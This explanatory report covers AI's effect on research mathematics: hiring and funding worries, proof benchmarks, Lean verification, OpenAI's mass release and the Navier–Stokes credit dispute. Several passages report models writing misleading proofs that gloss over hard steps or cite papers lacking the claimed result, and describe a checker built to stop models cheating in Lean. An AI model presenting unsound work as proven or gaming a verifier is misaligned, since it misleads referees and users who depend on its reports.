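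Many respondents worried about how universities would choose whom to hire. Howlett (2026) observes in *The summer AI ate math* that a few months before the congress, any one of that summer's big AI results would have been enough to win a young mathematician a coveted tenure-track job. If AI can produce such results, a hiring committee learns less about an applicant from a list of theorems. One respondent asked how committees will know "that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". The respondent added that tenured professors had proved their expertise before AI arrived.

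Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to rely much more on talks, interviews and long conversations. That would make it harder for applicants to get a job with papers they don't understand. It could also favour applicants who speak confidently or already know the right people, a bias that publication records partly guard against. Another survey respondent feared that if the criteria stay as they are, the job market will become a struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Of the 181 respondents who said how they pay for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pockets.

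For some, more jobs would not solve the problem. On 20 October, an anonymous doctoral student announced in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) that they would leave academia after graduating. The student's reason was a growing conviction that the profession was turning into "something I did not sign up for", rather than job security or AI's superior ability. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged tenured colleagues to read the letter because many students think the same way.

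Opinions among the young varied. One respondent found it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, because the field would need more people to keep up with it. Another was relieved that AI might end the pressure to publish constantly. A third thought it inconsistent to believe that mathematics is beautiful and then give it up because a machine does it better. But few senior mathematicians offered students much reassurance. Madore (2026) began *Letter to a worried student* by saying that the mathematical community, himself included, was "extremely concerned", and said he couldn't promise anything.

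### Who would pay?

One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between paying 2,000 for a professor's AI use and 40,000 a year for a postdoc. The respondent added that AI companies profit from the cheaper choice and insist that it is just as good. The comparison leaves out what a postdoc does besides proving theorems, such as teaching and later becoming a professor, and the respondent feared that administrators would overlook this.

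Governments could make a similar calculation. When Understanding AI's reporter asked about funding, the mathematician Michael Harris and the historian Rodrigo Ochigame both cited a White House report as an example of an argument that might lead to cuts. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, submitted the report to President Trump on 21 July, two days before the press conference in Philadelphia.

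Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, argues that American research has become too dependent on "a narrow set of legacy institutions". He wants federal agencies to put individual scientists first and to fund a wider range of organisations. McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*, summarises the plan as sending money to researchers with big ideas rather than to elite universities. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy expert at the University of Michigan, told *Physics World* that the administration wants "to destroy universities" and has no respect for basic research.

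Kratsios writes more favorably about mathematics itself. His case study is about proof-checking software such as Lean. More than twenty people spent 18 months trying to write out a proof of the prime number theorem, a classic result on how common primes are, and got stuck. A start-up then used AI to finish the job in three weeks. Kratsios suggests that the profession could come to include people who design proof strategies, specialists who contribute their knowledge, and practitioners who direct AI tools. In this passage, he does not propose replacing mathematicians or cutting their grants.

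Some of his other recommendations could help young mathematicians. He wants more graduate fellowships that students can take from one university to another, more support for early-career researchers to work independently, and institutes where researchers can pursue fundamental questions for a long time. His general argument, which is not about legacy institutions, may be more worrying for mathematics. Kratsios expects that as intelligence becomes abundant, the constraints on progress will "shift from generating ideas to realizing them in the physical world". An official who took this seriously would spend money on laboratories, instruments and factories. Pure mathematics produces ideas and needs almost no equipment, so it would be an obvious place to cut spending.

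Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect continued demand for mathematicians. Students still want human teachers, even though excellent lectures have been free online for years. Universities generally can't spend endowments for academic mathematics on anything else. AI safety may create new jobs. Mathematics PhDs who leave academia have historically found good work. Society might also pay to keep experts in reserve, much as it keeps fire departments for emergencies.

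These are better reasons to expect mathematics departments to stay open in the near future than to expect them to hire today's students. An endowment can preserve a professor's post for decades without creating a new one. Jobs outside academia are a less reliable fallback than before if AI replaces other analytical work too, as Sutherland fears when he calls mathematicians "the canaries in the coal mine". Etingof and Gerovitch concede that no meaningful long-term prediction is possible.

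It is unclear whether any of this has changed the number of jobs yet. Brandenberger and colleagues asked about expectations but did not count posts, admissions or grants, and neither Understanding AI nor The Washington Post gives figures for them. The respondents' complaints are mostly about the future. They fear that administrators will cut posts, but in the published answers no one identifies a post that a university has already cut because of AI. The students and postdocs who were deciding in October whether to apply for new positions won't appear in admissions and hiring figures until 2027.

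## Who checks the proofs, and what do the companies leave out?

Human experts still do most of the checking, and AI systems can now write proofs much faster than experts can read them. A program can check the steps of a proof written in Lean, but a person has to check that the Lean version states the right problem. AI companies have usually said little about how often their models fail, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust the next proof.

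### How referees check a proof

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, an editor asks one or more specialists to read it. These referees look for errors, judge whether the result is new and important, and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting the paper. They are usually anonymous and unpaid. The process takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

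The system copes partly because proofs have always been slow to write. Someone who has spent a year on a proof has usually gone over it many times and has a reputation to protect. But anyone with a chatbot can produce a long manuscript in an afternoon without knowing whether any of it is right. Thomas Bloom has described people submitting hundreds of pages of AI-written mathematics that they can't read themselves, which leaves all the checking to whoever receives them.

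The unit distance proof was much easier to deal with because OpenAI's paper was only 18 pages long and experts could check it fairly easily. The company's own mathematicians had also verified the argument first. The people Bloom describes can't verify their proofs themselves, and few of them could persuade nine experts to read them.

AI proofs can also be harder to read than human ones of the same length. A human author usually writes most carefully about the hardest step, which shows a referee where to look. AI solutions often do the reverse. When Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had experts grade 39 of them for *First Proof Second Batch*, the solutions tended to cover routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps. Some relied on "standard arguments" for a key claim, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. One was so pedantic that referees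 struggled to follow the reasoning.

Daniel Litt had noticed something similar in an earlier round of tests, in which the models solved perhaps eight of ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that students also make mistakes, but not on purpose, whereas "the models are not very honest". Martin Hairer told Johnson in June that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way". A referee who can't assume the author is acting in good faith has to check every line, because a crucial mistake may be deep inside a tedious calculation.

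### Why "half the time" is not enough

Melanie Matchett Wood objected that OpenAI does not publish its model's failures. Sébastien Bubeck replied that in repeated runs the model solved the unit distance problem about half the time.

This success rate is good evidence that the proof was not a one-in-a-million fluke. But it covers only a single problem, which people were discussing only because the model had solved it. Wood was asking instead how often the model's claimed proofs are correct.

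Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 open problems. The model can solve 20 of them, each about half the time, so a single run through the list produces about 10 correct proofs. On the other 980 problems it usually gives up, but 5% of the time it writes a wrong proof that looks convincing. That adds 49 wrong proofs, so only about one in six of its proofs is correct. If the model wrote a convincing wrong proof only 0.5% of the time, about two thirds would be correct, and Bubeck's "about half the time" would be true in both cases.

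An automated grader like the one OpenAI used in May would remove some of the wrong proofs, but how many depends on how often the grader makes mistakes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results such as the unit distance proof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but these results leave several other questions open.

### Tao's four complaints

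Terence Tao raised a broader version of Wood's objection in his lecture at the July congress in Philadelphia. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes him as saying that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical ability has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. He also said that nobody knows how much mathematicians guided the model, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They also complain that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems.

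The complaint about human help had a recent example in February 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from First Proof, the mathematicians' project to test AI. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as admitting that "we sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". Such hints can greatly reduce how much a model has to search. Silicon Reckoner considers this a breach of the project's rules, but Abouzaid and colleagues, who run the project, write that they did not enforce any rules in that round.

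Solutions can overlap with the literature to different degrees. The ten that GPT-5 merely found in other people's papers in October 2025 are at one extreme, and a proof with entirely new ideas would be at the other. The unit distance proof is somewhere in between because it combines old tools in a new way. Mathematicians do legitimate research this way too, so the overlap is not a fault, but experts can take a long time to work out how much there is.

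All four complaints apply to the unit distance proof, but two apply less strongly. The published prompt addresses much of the worry about human guidance, and the nine readers traced the earlier work. The complaints about failures and cost, which Sawin had also raised, still stand.

OpenAI disclosed a little more about cost after the congress. In a 1 August post quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, it announced ten more results and said the tokens needed to solve them cost roughly $2,000. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. But that figure covers only the ten successes, and the full cost of solving open problems with AI also includes what the company spent on problems the model did not solve.

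### First Proof runs its own test

First Proof's organisers had learned from their February round how hard checking could be. They had published ten problems and let anyone try them for a week, but did not grade the solutions. Some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work mathematicians had done. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

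Abouzaid and colleagues ran all the tests themselves in the second round, which was graded at Harvard in June. The unpublished human proofs were limited to eight pages. The mathematicians who contributed the problems promised not to work for AI companies during the project. They also tried their problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes, in a setting that kept no data, and none of the models solved any of the ten. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

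One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used directly with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check each other's work. One came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from Princeton, and one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Tao co-led the UCLA team. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

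The 30 experts spent two days grading the answers, without knowing which system had written which. At least two experts read each answer. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers told them to treat revisions as minor if a referee would trust another expert to fix the error without seeing the correction. Either of the top two grades counted as a pass.

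*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine members of the UCLA team, warns that the total of seven solved problems combines the successes of four systems and is not a score of 70% for any of them. Scientific American reports six or seven passes for the best system, the harness from Zurich and Aarhus, and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It gives ranges because some answers were borderline.

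The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Problem 4, a geometry question, had taken Larry Guth only about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Running the four systems on Problem 4 cost about $1,250 in total, including $951 for the harness from Zurich and Aarhus.

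This design deals with most of Tao's complaints, since the organisers published every answer, the cost and the complete logs. But keeping the problems secret could not prevent overlap with earlier work. Three systems solved Problem 2 by translating a published proof of a similar theorem into the new setting. The larger limitation is that First Proof tests only publicly available models. An unreleased model found the unit distance proof, and in the February round the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

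The scores rose quickly. In October, First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round, in which five systems attempted ten new problems. The harness from Zurich and Aarhus answered nine correctly. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra answered seven on its own, for $36 in total. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems. Another system, based on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every answer.

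Part of the improvement may come from changes in the test. The third round allowed longer proofs, and the organisers deducted marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to give no answer instead. *From Solvers to Research* therefore advises against pooling the two rounds into one success rate. The penalty is sensible because a wrong proof takes a referee at least as much time as a right one. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, had called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

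### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof needs dozens of experts every time it tests a system, and its problems already have answers. Epoch AI wanted a test without either limitation. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, picking those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it. The AI systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so no human had to check the proofs for errors.

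Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and run calculations. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 settled none.

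Astra also disproved the oldest conjecture on the list during this run, but the attempt did not count because it cost $405. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

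The researchers then let Astra retry many of the problems with larger budgets and varying settings. These attempts do not count towards the score, but they directly measure what Wood and Tao said was missing.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
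| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | Not settled | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts (70%) on the five problems it solved at least once, and in 14 of 192 attempts (about 7%) across the whole table. A company that announced only those five solutions could truthfully report a 70% success rate on them.

The same problem applies to costs. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results may be accurate in the same limited sense and leave out just as much of the total spending.

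The 3% score probably understates what the models can do, because they had to both find a proof and write it in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance proof as an example. A Lean version of that 18-page proof ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked one deep result that the paper could cite. A model that found the same proof during this test might well have run out of money before finishing the Lean version, and scored nothing.

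Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions from any source, with any budget, so it is not a new benchmark score. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### What Lean settles

A small core program in Lean, called the kernel, checks proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom also had to guard against a model that cheats, so they used a checker called Comparator. It requires the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on to be identical to those in a trusted copy of the conjecture. It rejects a proof that assumes anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, or that uses the placeholder "sorry" where an argument is missing. It then rechecks the whole proof in the kernel from scratch.

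If a proof passes Lean's check, nobody needs to look for a mistake in its reasoning, which saves a referee a lot of work when an AI has written 200 pages of argument. Lean may have bugs, but Epoch AI expects them to let a false proof through very rarely.

Lean can't check whether the trusted copy says what the mathematician meant, and small conventions can change a statement's meaning. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because subtraction has to give some answer and that system has no negative numbers. So the harmless-looking claim that subtracting b from a and then adding b again always gives a is false for these numbers in Lean, and a model could "disprove" it in one line. Research statements involve many more definitions, and any of them could introduce a similar error.

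Even when a problem is translated faithfully into Lean, a proof may settle less than it seems to. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and parts of problems. It settled nine, and Lean accepted all nine proofs. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. In two cases the proofs covered only some parts or a variant, and the original problems are still open.

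The seventh problem depended on what Erdős meant by "density", which no proof checker could determine. Density is the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share never settles on one value as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish an upper density from a lower one. The AI system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open.

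Someone who knows the problem therefore has to read the formal statement, which is far less work than reading a proof. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated for FrontierMath Erdős, and volunteers had already written the other 50. Epoch AI still warned that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may exist. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, made the same point about OpenAI's ten results of 1 August and added that a mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters. Lean does not help with that judgement or with understanding why a theorem is true.

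AI can now also write proofs in Lean. On 11 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on AI and mathematics, ran a headline saying that this ability "is changing math". If it becomes cheap enough, journals could ask for a Lean version with every AI-written proof, and referees could spend their time on the statement and its importance.

### OpenAI's release of 372 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, which tested the whole system of checking at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counts 63% of the problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the evidence no longer supports the suspicion that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples.

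OpenAI provided Lean proofs of the main results for 42% of the papers. Leech and colleagues give this percentage directly after the shares of problems, so it is easy to misread as 42% of the problems. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives the count as 300 out of 719 manuscripts, which excludes the three that had already gone. Human readers still need to check the remaining 419 papers in the usual way.

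First Proof needed 30 experts for two days to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that rate, checking the 419 papers would take more than 300 experts two days. The real number is surely higher, since one of the papers in the release is 199 pages long. Experts in the right specialities may also be busy already with each other's work.

OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and by 10 October it had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal for research at this level. The 17 papers are about 2% of the release, but they include only mistakes found in the first four days, so the full error rate could be higher. Finding these mistakes so quickly suggests that mathematicians were reading closely.

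Some of the results also depend on each other. One paper answers a famous question by proving, in 62 pages, that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on new results in two other papers from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a referee would need to check all three papers.

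The 199-page paper has been checked much more thoroughly. It proves that the zeta function, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out before. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and someone else has repeated the check. The formal statement is only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Lean's library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch. Most of the other Lean proofs had not been checked this closely. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed in general that the formal statements matched the original problems.

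This time OpenAI answered part of Wood's and Tao's criticism. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means the model solved roughly 9% of them at least in part, and about 6% fully. An earlier announcement reported a rate of 45%, which shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of problems. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost between $100 and $1,000. The zeta function paper was an exception because OpenAI did not obtain it by the standard procedure.

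OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The 4,000 figure is a count of problems, so it only partly answers Wood's question. About 3,600 of those problems are not in the release. The model may have reported no solution for nearly all of them, or it may have written hundreds of convincing wrong proofs that OpenAI's own checks caught. If it wrote that many wrong proofs, readers would have good reason to be much more wary of the 419 papers without Lean proofs.

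Mathematicians disagreed about whether OpenAI should have released so much at once. Signal Desk complained that the work of checking was "landing on everyone else". A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports that people on social media widely mocked this sentence. He joined in by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught genius Ramanujan who had wanted all his strange new identities.

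Aaronson is right that good mathematics is welcome even when nobody asked for it. But Hardy had only one correspondent to deal with, and could write back to ask him how he had obtained his results. Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, and he stressed that the association speaks only for its own members.

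## Who gets the credit when a machine finds the proof?

Under rules that publishers adopted in 2023, an AI model can't be an author, so people have to put their names on its proofs. Mathematicians have not agreed on who those people should be, or on what they owe to everyone else whose work contributed to the result. Kowal listed authorship among the open questions in July. Authorship caused little trouble over the unit distance proof, but in September it led to a bitter public dispute over a million-dollar problem.

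### What an author does

The names on a mathematics paper show who found the result. This recognition is most of the reward for proving a theorem, which rarely earns anyone money. Readers also use the names to see whom to contact about a mistake, and who must correct or withdraw the paper if the mistake is serious. Universities use lists of papers to decide whom to hire and promote.

Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, as the nine did on the companion paper, so the order doesn't show who did what. Readers assume that every author contributed something substantial and vouches for the whole paper, but authors often rely on each other. Gowers wrote in the companion paper that he could not assess the disproof in detail, though several of his co-authors could.

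A person who finds a proof gets the credit and is also responsible for its errors. A model has no career to advance or reputation to lose, and its developer may have replaced it by the time a reader finds a gap in the proof.

### Who could claim the unit distance proof?

In the companion paper, Alon and colleagues introduce the theorem with the words "The following result is due to an internal model at OpenAI". They claim for themselves only a simplified and somewhat more general version of the proof, but they don't list the model as an author. Separately, they thank ChatGPT in brackets for finding a convenient reference for a bound on the class number.

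OpenAI's developers have a claim to credit because there would be no proof without their model. But they built a general-purpose model, not one for this problem. Telescope makers don't normally get authorship for discoveries people make with their telescopes, although a telescope, unlike the model, doesn't write up its results.

Lijie Chen ran the model, but automated systems wrote the problem statement and picked out the answer. Choosing a good question is often a large part of research, and Erdős had done most of that in 1946. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof and, like authors, would have had to explain why they had believed it if it had been wrong.

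Because OpenAI's paper includes the model's original answer, readers can see how much people changed, which no list of names could show them.

The nine mathematicians have the simplest claim to credit, because they wrote and signed a proof of their own. They also credit individual ideas in it, such as Sawin's use of a single split prime. They did more than check the machine's proof, but they don't claim the discovery.

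The credit due to earlier mathematicians is the hardest to judge. In the companion paper's abstract, the nine credit the proof's key ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, by Golod and Shafarevich, and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. They don't explain "in retrospect", but they had good reason to be careful, because an expert can recognise an old idea in a new proof without knowing how it got there. The pigeonhole step resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh used, but many details differ, and the model might have adapted their version or worked out its own.

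Melanie Matchett Wood explained why the usual rules of citation don't help assign credit here. Mathematicians must cite work that influenced them. If a person had published this argument without citing the closely related papers, colleagues would have assumed the person didn't know of them and had found the ideas independently. But a model trained on the literature is in some sense familiar with all of it, so a missing citation isn't evidence that it found the ideas independently.

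Wood blamed ChatGPT's paper for the missing references, but people had already edited it, so they share the responsibility for what it left out.

She expects many papers to contain ideas that an AI suggested, and wants mathematicians to agree on how to cite such ideas. If a chatbot offers a student a trick it absorbed from a little-known paper, the student can honestly thank the chatbot and still deprive the paper's author of credit, without the student or the author ever finding out.

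Victor Wang thought the model's recorded reasoning probably showed it using the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He asked whether they had imagined that an AI might one day derive headline results from it, possibly with large financial consequences. He also asked whether mathematicians who post their papers freely online want them to be freely available to AI as well. Better citations would give these mathematicians recognition but would not give them a share of any money made from their work.

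### What the publishing rules cover

The main rules on AI authorship date from 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. That January, arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post papers before publication, said that papers should not list AI language tools as authors and should report any significant use of them. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced.

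The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, took the same position a month later. It reasoned that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Large publishers such as Springer Nature and Elsevier adopted similar rules. Publishers may have changed the details since, but the companion paper of May 2026 fits the 2023 approach, since it discloses the model's role and doesn't list the model as an author.

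These rules work well when a chatbot tidies sentences or checks a calculation, but less well when it finds the whole proof. If an author must have contributed substantially to the discovery, the proof may have no author. If taking responsibility is enough, anyone able to check a machine's proof can sign it and add it to their list of publications. This gives readers someone to write to, but it makes the list much less useful to a hiring committee.

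### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the speed of an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official description offers four statements to prove. In A and B, the motion always stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The related Euler equations describe a fluid without friction.

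Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed an unusual way to construct blowups. They combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions, in layers, into one that breaks down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. The outside force in each layer was smooth, but the total force was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions.

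Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth, with a great deal of help from AI models, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. On 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations that passed Lean's check, and they started turning it into something people could read.

Then rumours spread. A post on X predicting that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes reached 3.4 million views, although every detail in it was wrong, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*. On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge had results in the area and would post them shortly. On 6 September, he learned on a video call with the company that it had a proof for Navier–Stokes itself.

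Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster released the pair's results and his account of what had happened. OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later. Buckmaster apologised for the state of his papers, saying that one "can only be described as AI slop", and blamed the pressure to publish early. He credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic approach and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

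#### Did OpenAI follow their approach?

OpenAI agrees that rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted its effort. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start to 1 September, when the company heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI says it realised only later whom the rumours were about.

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI also learned which approach they were taking. He says that he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem with a smooth outside force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find this approach in a few days. He also says that OpenAI first told him its model had been given only the problem statement. During the calls, he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried several things and started with easier problems.

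OpenAI openly describes that larger effort in its published account, saying it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and send each other messages. Other agents tried easier questions, and about 100 of them solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. Staff used Codex to pass the most useful insights from one group to another. The proof was finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start.

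At a press briefing, Sébastien Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt OpenAI's models. He said the company's Euler proof used totally different means from theirs. But its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The similarity is weak evidence of a leak, because versions C and D are in the official problem description, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But even a vague rumour that someone has solved a famous problem is useful. It suggests that current tools can solve the problem, which makes it easier to justify spending what Bubeck estimated at several million dollars.

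#### Did the model learn from their drafts?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

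OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. At first, the company also said that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. (De-identified data has had names and similar details removed.)

A day later, OpenAI gave The New York Times a stronger denial, saying it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the denial.

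If true, this rules out the most worrying possibility, because the pair made their main progress in August. But the denial doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts, and it covers only two months of Buckmaster's, while their collaboration had lasted about a year. The dates don't settle the question either, because OpenAI says it began training the new model on 28 August, six days after the pair's Euler proof had passed Lean's check.

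On 13 September, Popular AI (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that no evidence proved that the pair's private work had trained the model. That fairly describes the case against OpenAI, but it doesn't clear the company, because outsiders can't search its training data. Anyone who develops an unpublished idea with a company's AI model is in the same position. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, also asked whether AI companies are competing with their own customers.

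#### Who would have signed the paper?

Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI tried to negotiate over authorship. Scientific American reports that one proposal would have made him the sole author of a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result, with an acknowledgement that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because Alpöge works for Anthropic. He also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

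Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. The company says it contacted the pair to offer a simultaneous release and recognise their priority, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly confirmed part of Buckmaster's story in a post on X. He said OpenAI offered to let the pair release first and suggested they get the prize, and that Buckmaster could also have been lead author of a rewritten proof. Altman said it was harder to offer this to Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who did not want to talk to OpenAI anyway. He added that the company was open to other solutions.

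Even on this friendlier account, the offer makes little sense as a way of giving credit. Buckmaster had not seen the proof, and OpenAI says that neither man influenced it. If so, neither was its author in the usual sense. If their earlier work was enough to earn authorship, both men earned it. The 2023 rules prevent a machine from being an author, but they can't ensure that the human author is the right one. They would probably have allowed this arrangement, as long as Buckmaster checked the proof, took responsibility for it and disclosed the model's role.

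#### What has been settled since?

The two sides largely agree on who was first to solve what. OpenAI credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with first solving the Euler problem with a smooth outside force, and claims priority for Navier–Stokes. Both teams owe a great deal to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story in comments to Quanta Magazine. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to do it themselves, but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

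Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of attribution and other values. The private data question was still in dispute then, but the medallists' objection did not depend on the answer.

On 21 November, *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof* (Shaw, 2026) reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge said they had closed a loophole in OpenAI's proof with a new write-up, also produced with the help of AI. OpenAI's proof had passed Lean's check, so the loophole is more likely to concern what the theorem covers than a mistake in the reasoning. If the pair are right, they have a stronger claim to part of the credit for Navier–Stokes than they had in September.

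### Who should get the prize for the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, found with an unreleased version of Claude. Geekweek Interia's *Odkrycie za milion dolarów. Model Claude wyprzedził matematyków* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, told the BBC that discussions were continuing and the institute had made no decision.

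The Clay Mathematics Institute has plenty of time to decide, because it can't award the prize before December 2028 unless it changes its rules. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication or an approved equivalent. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof. Alpöge posted his proof on his own website in a formal programming language instead of publishing a traditional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

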